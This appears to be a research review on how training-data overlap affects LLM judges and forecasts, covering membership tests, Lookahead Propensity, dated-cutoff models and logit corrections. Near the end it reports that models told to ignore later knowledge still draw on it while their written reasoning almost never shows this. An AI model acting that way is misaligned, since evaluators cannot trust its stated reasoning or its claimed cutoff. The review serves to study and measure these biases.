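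Searching the training corpus for phrases from a judge's written assessment might reveal that a criticism repeats a published review of the paper. But a match doesn't prove that the matching document caused the wording, and the researchers warn against that interpretation. Reviewers have written "the paper is well written and easy to follow" many thousands of times, so a judge could produce that phrase without drawing on any particular review.

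### What exact matching misses

Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer came first. A paraphrased abstract would cause the same problem. A PDF can also cause it if the software that extracts the text splits words at line endings or garbles the equations.

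Searching for sentences from a paper also misses most of what other people wrote about it. A reviewer may call it only "this submission", and a reporter may name the university and the finding but not the title. To find these texts, an evaluator has to search for authors' names near topic words and read the results.

The opposite error also occurs. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may still overlap heavily with text in it. Shi and colleagues had planned to include arXiv papers in their tests, but none of the supposedly unseen papers met their 20% limit on overlap. The same papers may have been elsewhere in the data, or they may have repeated passages from earlier ones. Either way, exposure varies by degree between "unseen" and "seen", which is a reason to measure it as a quantity.

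### Perplexity and Min-K% Prob

Without the corpus, the main evidence is how well the model predicts the text. If the model gives the first token probability *p*₁, the second *p*₂ and so on, each time having read the tokens before it, then for a text of *n* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

The table gives invented probabilities for a sentence of ten tokens, before and after a model trains on it.

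| | We | train | a | small | model | on | text | from | the | web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Before training, the logarithms average −1.61, so the perplexity is exp(1.61), or about 5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. After training, the perplexity is about 4.

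In this example only the surprising words changed. "The" and "on" are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen the sentence, so they add little information. Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed Min-K% Prob in 2024 to make use of this. With *K* set to 20, it works as follows:

1. Get the model's probability for every token in the text.
2. Take the 20% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Here that is two tokens, "small" (0.04) and "train" (0.05).
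3. Average their logarithms, which gives −3.11.
4. Compare the average with a threshold, and call the text seen if the average is higher.

After training, the two lowest probabilities are both 0.10, and their average log probability is −2.30. With a threshold of −2.7, the test would correctly classify the sentence as unseen before training and seen afterwards.

In practice, the evaluator has only one row of the table. A different sentence might score −2.30 even if the model never trained on it, because it uses plain words about a common subject. The test works only if training on a text changes its score by a lot compared with the ordinary differences between texts. *Gap-K%* (2026) explains that the change is often too small because a model sees each text only a few times among trillions of tokens.

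### How well the tests work on academic papers

In early tests, Min-K% Prob reached an average AUROC of 0.72 on Wikipedia articles and 0.88 on copyrighted books. AUROC measures how well a test ranks seen texts above unseen ones, and random guessing gives 0.50.

In a stricter 2026 evaluation, Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using the open training corpus to confirm which texts the models had seen. They chose seen and unseen texts with similar wording and, where possible, similar dates and quality. The best methods reached an average AUROC of only 0.68. One of them, Zlib, is among the oldest and simplest, and compares a text's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Min-K% Prob reached 0.66 overall and 0.57 on texts from the first and largest stage of training.

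The results varied a lot with the type of text. The table shows the average for the more effective methods.

| Type of text | Average copies in the training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| General web pages | 9.0 | 0.62 |
| School mathematics problems | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| Worked solutions to such problems | 1.3 | 0.90 |

The methods did no better than guessing on academic papers. That test used 268 seen and 268 unseen texts of about 800 tokens each, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so the methods may still have a slight ability to detect papers. The number of copies doesn't fully explain why some kinds of text were easier to detect than others, since the worked solutions were the easiest to detect and had few copies.

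Larger models may not help much. Averaged across the methods that don't need labelled examples, AUROC rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 at 13 billion parameters, but only to 0.61 at 32 billion. The leading closed models are probably much larger, and nobody can run this evaluation on them.

If, as these results suggest, training on a typical paper barely changes how predictable it is, then the added predictability can't raise its score much, even if judges reward low perplexity. Even at an AUROC of 0.55, the top of the margin of error, training would move a paper's test score by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. This may not hold for widely copied abstracts, since the papers in this test had only about one copy each.

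### Tests that detect the date instead

The early Wikipedia result came from a benchmark in which all the seen articles were from before 2017 and all the unseen ones from after 2023. Newer articles mention people, products and events that are absent from an older model's training data, so the model tends to give their words lower probabilities. A test could therefore separate the two groups by date, even if the model had been trained on neither.

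A simple way to check whether seen and unseen texts differ in wording is to train a classifier on the words alone, without the language model. If the classifier can separate the two groups, a membership test could also separate them by responding to the wording, so a good result on that test is weak evidence that it detects training data. In Shi and colleagues' matched sets, the classifier scored within 0.02 of guessing.

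When the texts were no longer matched, the results changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUROC for perplexity rose by 0.29, while that for Zlib fell by 0.31. On academic papers, one method gained 0.28 and another lost 0.17. Poor matching can therefore make a test look much better or much worse than it is.

The obvious way to choose a threshold for using these tests on a judge is to compare papers from before and after the judge's knowledge cutoff. Because those papers differ in date by design, the threshold may identify older papers, whether or not the judge has seen them.

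### Testing a set of papers

An evaluator can more easily find out whether a set of papers was in the training data than whether a single paper was. Averaging over many papers partly cancels the ordinary differences between them, but a shift caused by training remains.

Min-K% Prob had an AUROC of 0.57 on texts from the first stage of training. If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow normal curves with equal spread, training raised the scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts would then catch only about 8% of seen ones. But comparing the average scores of 250 possibly seen papers and 250 similar unseen ones would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With an AUROC of 0.52, the evaluator would need about 3,100 papers in each group for the same chance, and with 0.50 no number would be enough.

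A larger set doesn't correct for poor matching. If the unseen papers are newer, a larger set only makes the effect of the date look more certain. A positive result also applies only to the set as a whole, so an evaluator could learn from it that a collection of old conference papers is unsafe for validation, but not which papers to remove.

### Lookahead Propensity

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) uses token probabilities to estimate how familiar the text in a prompt looks to a model. It then tests whether the model's financial forecasts are more closely related to what happened when the text looks familiar. This avoids having to decide whether each text was in the training data.

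One of their examples is a headline from 28 July 2020, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". A model could reason that the loan is good for Kodak's share price. But if its training data includes the headline, it probably also includes the next day's news that the shares had risen by 318%.

Their measure of familiarity, Lookahead Propensity, is Min-K% Prob with *K* = 20, converted from a logarithm back to a probability. For the ten-token sentence above, it would be 0.045 before training and 0.10 after. They then fit the regression

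outcome = β₁ × prediction + β₂ × propensity + β₃ × (propensity × prediction) + error

β₁ measures how strongly the prediction is related to the outcome when the propensity is zero. β₃ measures how much stronger that relation becomes as the propensity rises, and a positive value is the sign of look-ahead bias. The reasoning is that a forecast may contain two things, what the text implies and some part of the later surprise. A model can only get the second from memory, so if more familiar texts bring more of it, the forecasts will follow the outcomes more closely.

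Gao and colleagues ran the test with Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. The model labelled about 91,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for a company's share price. A rise of one standard deviation in propensity strengthened the relation between these labels and the next day's returns by about 37% of its average strength. When the model predicted companies' investment from transcripts of about 74,000 earnings calls, the corresponding increase was 19%.

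Because Min-K% Prob detects training data poorly, a high propensity may often reflect plain wording rather than memorization. If clearly written headlines are easier to interpret, β₃ would be positive even if the model had memorized nothing. That effect should also appear in news published after the model's training ended, so the researchers repeated the headline test with the older Llama 2 on news from after its release. β₃ was slightly negative and not statistically significant. They report a probability of 0.033 for the difference from the earlier period, but the calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the earlier estimate as exact.

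A 2026 version of the paper replaces Min-K% Prob with a recall question. The model receives a company's name and a date, but not the headline, and must answer "up", "down" or "unknown" when asked how the share price moved. The propensity is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down". It averaged 0.41 for 2012 to 2023 and fell to less than 0.00001 in 2024, after Llama 3.3's training cutoff. This change is far clearer than membership tests usually show.

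With the new measure, each step up in the model's label (from bad to neutral, or neutral to good) went with a next-day return that was 0.14 percentage points higher when the propensity was zero and 0.30 points higher when it was one. A one-standard-deviation rise in propensity strengthened the relation by 32% for headlines and 12% for earnings calls.

The check on later data is less convincing than Gao and colleagues suggest. They report that β₃ was no longer statistically significant in 2024, but that sample had only 7,568 headlines. By their figures, a one-standard-deviation rise in propensity still went with an increase of about 0.058 points in the label's effect, compared with 0.067 before the cutoff. For earnings calls, the increase was larger after the cutoff (0.091) than before (0.065). These later estimates are too uncertain to show that the increase disappeared. Tiny differences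 in the model's readiness to answer might instead reflect how well known a company is.

Memory also can't explain most of the model's success with headlines. The label's overall relation to returns was about twice as strong in 2024 as in the earlier years, when the model could have remembered the outcomes.

### Applying the test to document scores

To test a judge for inflated validation, a researcher could use its score as the prediction and the conference's decision, the citation count or the experts' score as the outcome. A positive β₃ would then suggest that the judge does better where it has memorized more. Lu and colleagues similarly adjusted for GPT-4o's answers about which finance papers had been published.

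The measure of propensity needs to change first. News of a share price follows the headline within a day, so a model trained on one was probably trained on the other. A preprint may appear months before the decision and years before most of its citations, so familiarity with its abstract is poor evidence that the model was also trained on the outcome. The recall version suits papers better. The evaluator would give the model the paper's title, ask whether the conference accepted it, and add the probabilities of "accept" and "reject", leaving out "unknown".

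An evaluator who uses Min-K% Prob anyway should calculate it from the title and abstract alone, since every prompt contains the same marking instructions. The texts should also be similar in length, because the measure varies with length.

Controlling for fame is harder for papers than for companies. Gao and colleagues could compare a company's more familiar headlines with its less familiar ones because they had many headlines for each company, but a paper usually has only one decision. If famous papers are both easier to recall and easier to judge, β₃ will be positive even if the judge never uses its memory. Comparing papers within the same field and year would help a little, but the evaluator would still need a large set of papers from after the cutoff.

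The regression can also miss perfect recall. It measures how far the outcome moves with each unit of the prediction, and this slope is 1 both for a well-calibrated forecaster with no memory and for one who remembers every outcome exactly. It is above 1 only when memory is partial. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that β₃ can vanish if a model has memorized an outcome either completely or not at all, which is likely for accept/reject decisions. A safer test would compare the judge's accuracy, or its correlation with the outcome, between papers with high and low propensity. The evaluator would need about 1,000 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4.

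β₃ doesn't measure score bias. If a judge gives every familiar paper an extra 0.2 points, its scores still follow quality just as closely among those papers. For score bias, the evaluator needs the earlier model, where token probabilities could at most supply a rough measure of exposure.

### What an evaluator can do with different levels of access

When a model's weights and training corpus are both open, an evaluator can count copies of each paper in the corpus, search for its title near words such as "accepted" or "retracted", and check by hand a sample of papers that seem to be absent. The evaluator can then use the counts as the measure of exposure in the score-bias model. This is the only setting in which the evaluator can measure how often a membership test or recall probe is wrong. The results may not hold for a larger closed model with different training data.

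If a model's weights are public but its training data isn't, the evaluator can calculate perplexity and Min-K% Prob for every paper but can't confirm which papers the model saw. These measures are more useful for comparing large, well-matched sets of papers than for deciding whether a single paper was in the training data. The recall version of Lookahead Propensity is better when the concern is that the model remembers outcomes. It also works with some closed models, because it needs only the probabilities of the answer. Gao and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface gives probabilities for tokens the model writes but not for those in the prompt, so Min-K% Prob can't be calculated there.

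If the interface returns only text, the evaluator can ask the recall question many times and use the share of "accept" and "reject" answers as a rough measure of the model's propensity to give each one. This repeats the recall probes described earlier and has the same weaknesses.

A search of the public web can show that a paper was available for training. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* covers seven monthly snapshots (January to July 2025) of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If an abstract appears there, a developer with a later training cutoff could have used it. A paper missing from the snapshots could still have entered the training data through a PDF collection or a deal with a publisher.

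Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam for language models. For 13.8% of the questions, they found both substantial overlap and the correct answer online. They also ran two tests in which six models had to restore either a word removed from the question or a hidden wrong answer. On average, the models passed at least one test for 72.5% of the questions, which Reddy and Karmakar take as strong evidence of memorisation.

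That figure probably overestimates memorisation, because the baseline for the missing word assumes a random guess from the whole vocabulary, whereas the rest of the sentence often makes the word easy to guess. DeepSeek-R1 restored none of the missing words exactly but did best at partly restoring the hidden answers, so the format of its replies may have affected the results. An evaluator using this method on papers should remove details that are hard to guess, such as a sample size or the name of a dataset, and run the same test on papers published after the training cutoff to see how often the model guesses correctly.

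## Experiments on familiar text and on models with dated training data

The methods described so far look for traces of training in existing judges. Researchers can also compare how judges rate predictable and surprising text, or train models on text up to different dates and compare their predictions. Both approaches come closer to showing cause and effect, but neither has yet measured how training on a document changes the score a model gives it.

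### Higher ratings for predictable text

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. The dataset contained 100 news stories, each with 16 machine-written summaries. The researchers grouped the summaries by rating and used an older OpenAI model to measure each group's average perplexity. The table gives the results for coherence.

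| Coherence rating | Summaries, rated by GPT-4 | Summaries, rated by experts | Original stories, by GPT-4's rating | Original stories, by experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The summaries that GPT-4 rated highest were much more predictable than the ones it rated lowest, while those the experts rated highest and lowest differed little in predictability. Stureborg and colleagues call this familiarity bias. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable stories, and the experts did not. This second pattern is more relevant to training-data overlap, because the stories came from news websites and could have been in GPT-4's training data. But a plainly written story is also predictable, even if the model has never seen it.

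Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used predictability to explain why models favour their own answers. Their data came from conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they looked for the cause of self-preference in six open models. Four of these favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity, those four favoured their own answers about as much as other models' answers. The researchers concluded that models favour their own answers because those answers are predictable to them.

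Later work suggests that self-preference is weaker than it first appeared. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs that included one, so the pairs it lost were probably close, and any judge would make more mistakes on them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They measured how often a judge voted for its own inferior answer, then replaced that answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

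The control doesn't rule out a general preference for predictable text, because the substitute answers may have been just as predictable. But it makes self-preference weaker evidence for such a preference than it first appeared.

Some self-preference also remains after other controls. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models check whether computer code passed a set of tests. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, nine open judges were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failing code as unrelated models' failing code. Predictability is therefore unlikely to explain all of the self-preference.

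Recognition may have a separate effect. On the same coding tasks, the ratio was 1.88 when the judges identified the code as their own and 0.72 when they didn't. The difference was much smaller on an instruction-following test (1.16 against 1.09). For a judge, recognising its own output is different from recognising a document from training, so we can't infer from these figures how recognition affects the score of a research paper.

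*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gives another reason to separate the two. Judges changed their scores when the researchers changed only the stated author of an answer, which left its wording, and therefore its predictability, the same.

### How much predictability explains

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether perplexity explains why judges often prefer answers in English. They asked models to choose between a right and a wrong answer in different languages, using translations of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone would explain about 9% to 16% of the variation.

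They then added the answer's language to a regression that already included perplexity. Language explained further variation, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. Perplexity was hard to measure fairly. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in the judge's usual style before calculating it, and they acknowledge that errors in the rewriting could make perplexity look less important than it is. The English questions had also been public for longer than the translations, so overlap with the training data could account for part of the preference.

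In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether the training that turns a raw model into an assistant also makes it favour predictable writing. They used two families of models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, and had each judge compare 200 pairs of short stories by the other family. The assistant versions wrote more predictable stories than the raw models, but as judges they favoured predictable text only slightly more than the raw models did.

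The raw OLMo 2 model was already slightly more likely to choose predictable stories. Its probability of choosing a story rose by 5.7 percentage points for each one-unit fall in the story's average surprise per token (the natural logarithm of perplexity). In the ten-token example from the previous section, training lowered the sentence's perplexity from about 5 to 4, so its average surprise fell by 0.23 units. A fall of that size would raise the probability of choosing a story by only about 1.3 points. Zephyr's estimates leaned towards less predictable stories, but most were too uncertain to establish a direction.

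Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to make pairs of stories that were equal in quality but differed in predictability, and couldn't do it reliably. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story didn't make the result less predictable, and making its word choices more random produced stories that contradicted themselves. The two researchers then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of them. A judge that favours predictable text may therefore be responding correctly to coherence.

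None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on a document. A fluent new abstract can be more predictable to a model than an awkward one it trained on several times. To measure the effect, researchers would have to vary the model's exposure to a document while keeping the document's wording and quality the same.

Two studies look more directly at exposure, but neither measures the quality of documents. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often people, places and other entities appeared in OLMo's training data. The models' judgements of popularity followed these counts more closely than popularity on Wikipedia, especially for larger models. This is direct evidence that exposure can shape a model's judgement, but popularity is not the same as quality.

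*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. When the prompt asked for the "best" thing, all ten gave higher scores to more common words. Positive words are more common, and after an adjustment for this, the effect remained clear in only two models. When the prompt asked for the "worst" thing, the adjusted effect appeared in eight of the ten. Common words may therefore get higher scores partly because they appeared more often in the models' training data, but the result depends heavily on the prompt.

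### Building models with known cutoffs

A researcher can control exposure more directly by training models from scratch on text up to a fixed date. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models this way, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, selected by when a web crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may be much older, but it can't contain anything written after 2015. Training each model took about 2,000 A100 GPU-hours.

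The models then needed examples of how to follow instructions, and these could easily have introduced later knowledge. Existing example sets often come from modern models, so Yan and colleagues made about 60,000 new question-and-answer pairs for each year. A modern model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote them from that year's web pages. It was allowed to use only words from the source page and a fixed list of connecting words, and a script rejected pairs that contained any others.

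To check the cutoffs, the researchers measured perplexity, or how poorly each raw model predicted the text, on company news headlines from different quarters. For the 2020 model, relative perplexity began to rise around the end of its training data and kept rising. The other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. This is good evidence that the models weren't trained on large amounts of later news, but a few leaked documents could go undetected in an average over many headlines.

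He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a similar series called ChronoGPT-Instruct, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The underlying models were trained on dated web pages, news and scientific literature. The instruction examples were existing conversations that GPT-4.1 classified, with full confidence, as requiring no knowledge from after 1999. Every model in the series was tuned on the same examples.

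He and colleagues checked for leaks by asking the models to complete lists of US presidents and sentences about major events. The models answered correctly in 76 of 80 attempts for events within their training periods and in none of 76 attempts for later events. They also failed to name any later president. These tests would catch a substantial leak of famous facts, but would be much less likely to catch a single document about an obscure research paper.

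### What later training data added to stock forecasts

Yan and colleagues tested the effect of later knowledge with 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024. As in Gao and colleagues' test, a model labelled each headline good, neutral or bad, and the researchers compared the labels with the next day's returns. In the version without look-ahead bias, each headline was labelled by the model from the year before it was published, so the 2013 model labelled the 2014 headlines. In the other version, the 2024 model labelled all of them.

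With the earlier models, a label one standard deviation more favourable was associated with a return 28.3 basis points (0.283 percentage points) higher. With the 2024 model, the difference was 33.0 basis points. The regression controlled for each company's average return and for movements that affected all the companies on a given day.

The rise of 4.7 basis points, or about 17%, is consistent with the 2024 model remembering some outcomes. It could also come from the 2024 model being slightly better in general, since it averaged 41.8 on a set of general tests, compared with 39.4 for the 2013 model. Each estimate has a standard error of a little over 2 basis points, and Yan and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference between them.

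They do report a separate "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which comes from this regression:

return = β₁ × earlier label + β₂ × (later label − earlier label) + error

The earlier label comes from the previous year's model and the later one from the 2024 model. A positive β₂ means that when the labels differ, returns tend to move in the direction of the later label. β₂ was 0.47 percentage points per step in the label, or 26.4 basis points per standard deviation of the difference, with a *t*-statistic of 10.65.

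But β₂ would probably be positive even without look-ahead bias. If two equally good models each misread some headlines at random, their labels together would predict returns better than either model's labels alone. Adding a second model would therefore help whatever its cutoff.

The reported figures suggest that this happened. They imply that, for a given later label, the earlier label also adds about 0.22 percentage points per step, nearly half of what the later label adds, even though the earlier model can't have seen the outcome. Yan and colleagues could measure this effect by training two models from different random starting points on text up to the same date and running the same regression. Until they do, the rise from 28.3 to 33.0 is a better guide to the size of the bias than the premium.

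He and colleagues compared trading strategies based on headlines from 2007 to 2023. They measured success with the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by how much returns vary. The strategy using ChronoGPT-Instruct, which gave each year's headlines to a version trained only on earlier data, had a ratio of 0.95. Strategies using two ordinary models of similar or larger size, Qwen 1.5 1.8B and Llama 3.2 3B, had ratios of 1.53 and 1.76. He and colleagues conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictive power remains without look-ahead bias.

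The rest can't all be look-ahead bias, because the ordinary models had also trained on far more text, about 31 times more in Qwen's case. The smallest Llama model reached only 0.38 despite having seen later text, so differences in ability can easily outweigh any benefit from hindsight.

He and colleagues consider look-ahead bias modest, partly because their latest model didn't perform best in every period. They also suggest that a model interprets headlines best when it was trained on language from the same era. If so, look-ahead bias may have helped the latest model while the mismatch in language hurt it, and the two effects could have partly cancelled.

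### Correcting a large model without retraining it

Training a leading model again for each cutoff would be too expensive. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, instead adjust a large model's token probabilities as it writes. They use two small models, one trained on the information to forget and the other on information to keep. In the main version,

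adjusted probability ∝ large model's probability × (*q* / *p*)^α

Here *p* is the probability from the "forget" model, *q* is the probability from the "keep" model, and α sets the strength of the correction. The symbol ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a judge is about to write "accept" or "reject". These probabilities are invented for illustration.

| | Accept | Reject |
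|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "Forget" model (*p*) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "Keep" model (*q*) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Adjusted, α = 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The "forget" model gives "accept" a higher probability than the "keep" model does, so the correction lowers that probability. With α = 2, the correction reverses the verdict, which could be an overcorrection. Another version bans the tokens on which the small models differ most.

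Merchant and Levy tested the method on company mergers that Google's Gemma 3 27B had memorised. They split 41 deals into two sets and trained the small models to forget one set and keep the other. They then told Gemma that it was the end of the year before a deal and asked which companies the buyer might acquire. With both versions of the correction, Gemma named the real targets in the set to be forgotten significantly less often.

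The method did little damage to Gemma's general ability. Gemma's MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 77.6% with the main version of the method and to 75.1% with the version that bans tokens. Running two 4-billion-parameter models beside the 27-billion-parameter one adds about 30% to the computation for each token, and the two smaller models also have to be trained. Merchant and Levy also tried simple models that predict each word from the two before it. These need almost no computation to run and worked well against word-for-word recall, but slightly less well against knowledge of facts.

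Applying this to a judge would be harder because the evaluator needs the large model's token probabilities and small models that divide text into the same tokens. The small models must also expect the same answer format, or the correction may respond to a difference in formatting. Merchant and Levy had to retrain their small models on questions and answers written by the larger Gemma model to reduce this problem.

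The evaluator would also have to decide what information to remove from the judge. A list of conference decisions is easy to assemble, but a paper's reputation may be spread across thousands of later papers that build on it. A judge that no longer names a decision may still give the paper a higher score. The merger test doesn't show whether this happens, because Merchant and Levy had no version of Gemma trained without information about the deals to compare with the corrected one.

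### The missing experiment on document scores

The dated models' results concern share prices and may not apply to research papers, whose outcomes take far longer to become known. The models are also likely to be weak judges, since the instruction-tuned DatedGPT models scored between 23% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. They trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, which is enough for a title and abstract but not for most full papers.

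Larger open models can also be weak judges. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's tests, 7-billion-parameter judges usually preferred a story to a scrambled copy of it, but they chose the story that matched the prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. If a weak judge's scores show no effect of exposure, that may be because they contain little information of any kind.

Researchers could still use DatedGPT for a rough test of inflated validation. For each ICLR conference from 2017 to 2024, the previous year's model and the 2024 model would judge the submissions from their abstracts. If the 2024 model's advantage were largest for decisions that had been widely discussed, memory would be a likely explanation. The test would be uninformative if both models were right only about half the time on a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers.

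No published study appears to have trained a judge on some documents but not others and then had it score both. The closest design is in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*. The researchers randomly divided 111 short texts into 56 for further training and 55 to hold back, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the first group 16 times over. They measured how well statistical tests could tell the groups apart, but didn't ask the model to score the texts.

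*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested whether a model trained to score English essays favoured writers whose first language was common in its training examples. It found no such preference. Across 11 languages, the correlation between the number of examples and the score bias was −0.43, which was not statistically significant. Korean and Spanish had almost the same number of examples, 56 and 52, but biases in opposite directions. This is weak evidence against a large benefit from training on similar essays, and the study didn't test the effect of training on the same essay that is later scored.

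A direct experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose papers that are newer than an open model's training data and have expert scores.
2. Divide them at random into sets A and B.
3. Train one copy of the model on set A and another on set B, each mixed with the same ordinary text.
4. Give both copies the same instruction training, so that they can act as judges.
5. Have both copies score every paper, and subtract the score from the copy that hadn't seen the paper from the score from the copy that had.

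The average difference is the bias *b* from the earlier model of scores. Each paper is compared with itself, so its quality cancels out. If one copy gives higher scores overall, that difference also cancels, because each copy has seen half the papers.

The design also needs fewer papers than a comparison of two separate groups. Suppose papers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the REF's four-point scale, and the differences between the two copies' scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.05, the researchers would need about 280 papers in total. Comparing one model's scores for seen and unseen papers would take about 1,570 of each.

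Changing what the copies read would help separate the routes by which overlap can affect a score:

| Added training text | Effect it would measure |
|---|---|
| The paper alone | Familiar wording or recognition |
| The paper with an invented decision, chosen at random | Outcome recall |
| News praising the authors, but not the paper | Association with the authors |

The invented decisions are unrelated to the papers' quality, so if papers labelled "accepted" get higher scores than papers labelled "rejected", the judge must be using what it learned about the decisions. These models would contain false claims about real papers, so the researchers would need to keep them private.

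The number of copies matters as much as the type of text. Academic papers in the membership tests described earlier appeared in the training data about once on average, so we could infer little about an ordinary paper from an effect that appears only after 16 repetitions. The researchers should therefore test one copy as well as several, and place them at different points in training, because a model may retain more of the text it was trained on last. They should also repeat the experiment with models of different sizes, because larger models tend to memorise more, and the judges that conferences and universities are likely to use are much larger than the models most researchers can afford to train.

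## Telling the model to ignore what it knows, and hiding what the document is

Training a separate judge for every cutoff date is expensive, so evaluators more often tell the judge to ignore what it knows about later events, or remove the names and wording that would let it recognise the document. In the most thorough test of such an instruction, models kept about half of the advantage that later knowledge gave them. Hiding a paper's authors reduces bias for or against them, but models can often guess the authors anyway, and a fair judgement may depend on the removed details.

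### Forecasts with a simulated cutoff

A model told to ignore later events has probably seen the answer but must behave as if it hadn't. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this simulated ignorance and compares it with true ignorance, where the answer became known only after the model's training ended.

They gave nine models 477 yes/no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the answers to the other 276 came after the latest one. The researchers told every model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than any of the answers, and asked for the probability of a "yes". They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for one question is

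Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The test of the instruction is then

gap = average score on questions the models couldn't know − average score on questions they had to treat as unknown

If the instruction worked perfectly and the two sets of questions were equally hard, the gap would be zero.

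The instruction closed 48% of the gap. The remaining gap was 0.086 for the three reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, and 0.064 for the other six. These figures imply that the average gap fell from roughly 0.14 to 0.07. The instruction closed the most of the gap for business questions (91%) and the least for politics and geopolitics (33%). Li and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to set aside heavily reported events, such as elections.

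The models' written reasoning rarely showed the problem. An automated audit found no reference to later information in 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations and 98.2% of the other models'. The reasoning models' explanations were also more often logically consistent (99.4% against 96.7%), yet these models had the larger gap. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning to the instruction didn't help, and the gaps became 0.097 and 0.067.

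A few explanations did contain obvious leaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash put the chance of a new country joining NATO in 2023 at 100%, citing approval by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) measured such leaks in the explanations of three models given a date instruction, and found leakage rates of 1.0% to 5.2%, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% on questions whose answers the models couldn't know. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such counts miss much of the effect, because a forecast can draw on knowledge that the explanation leaves out.

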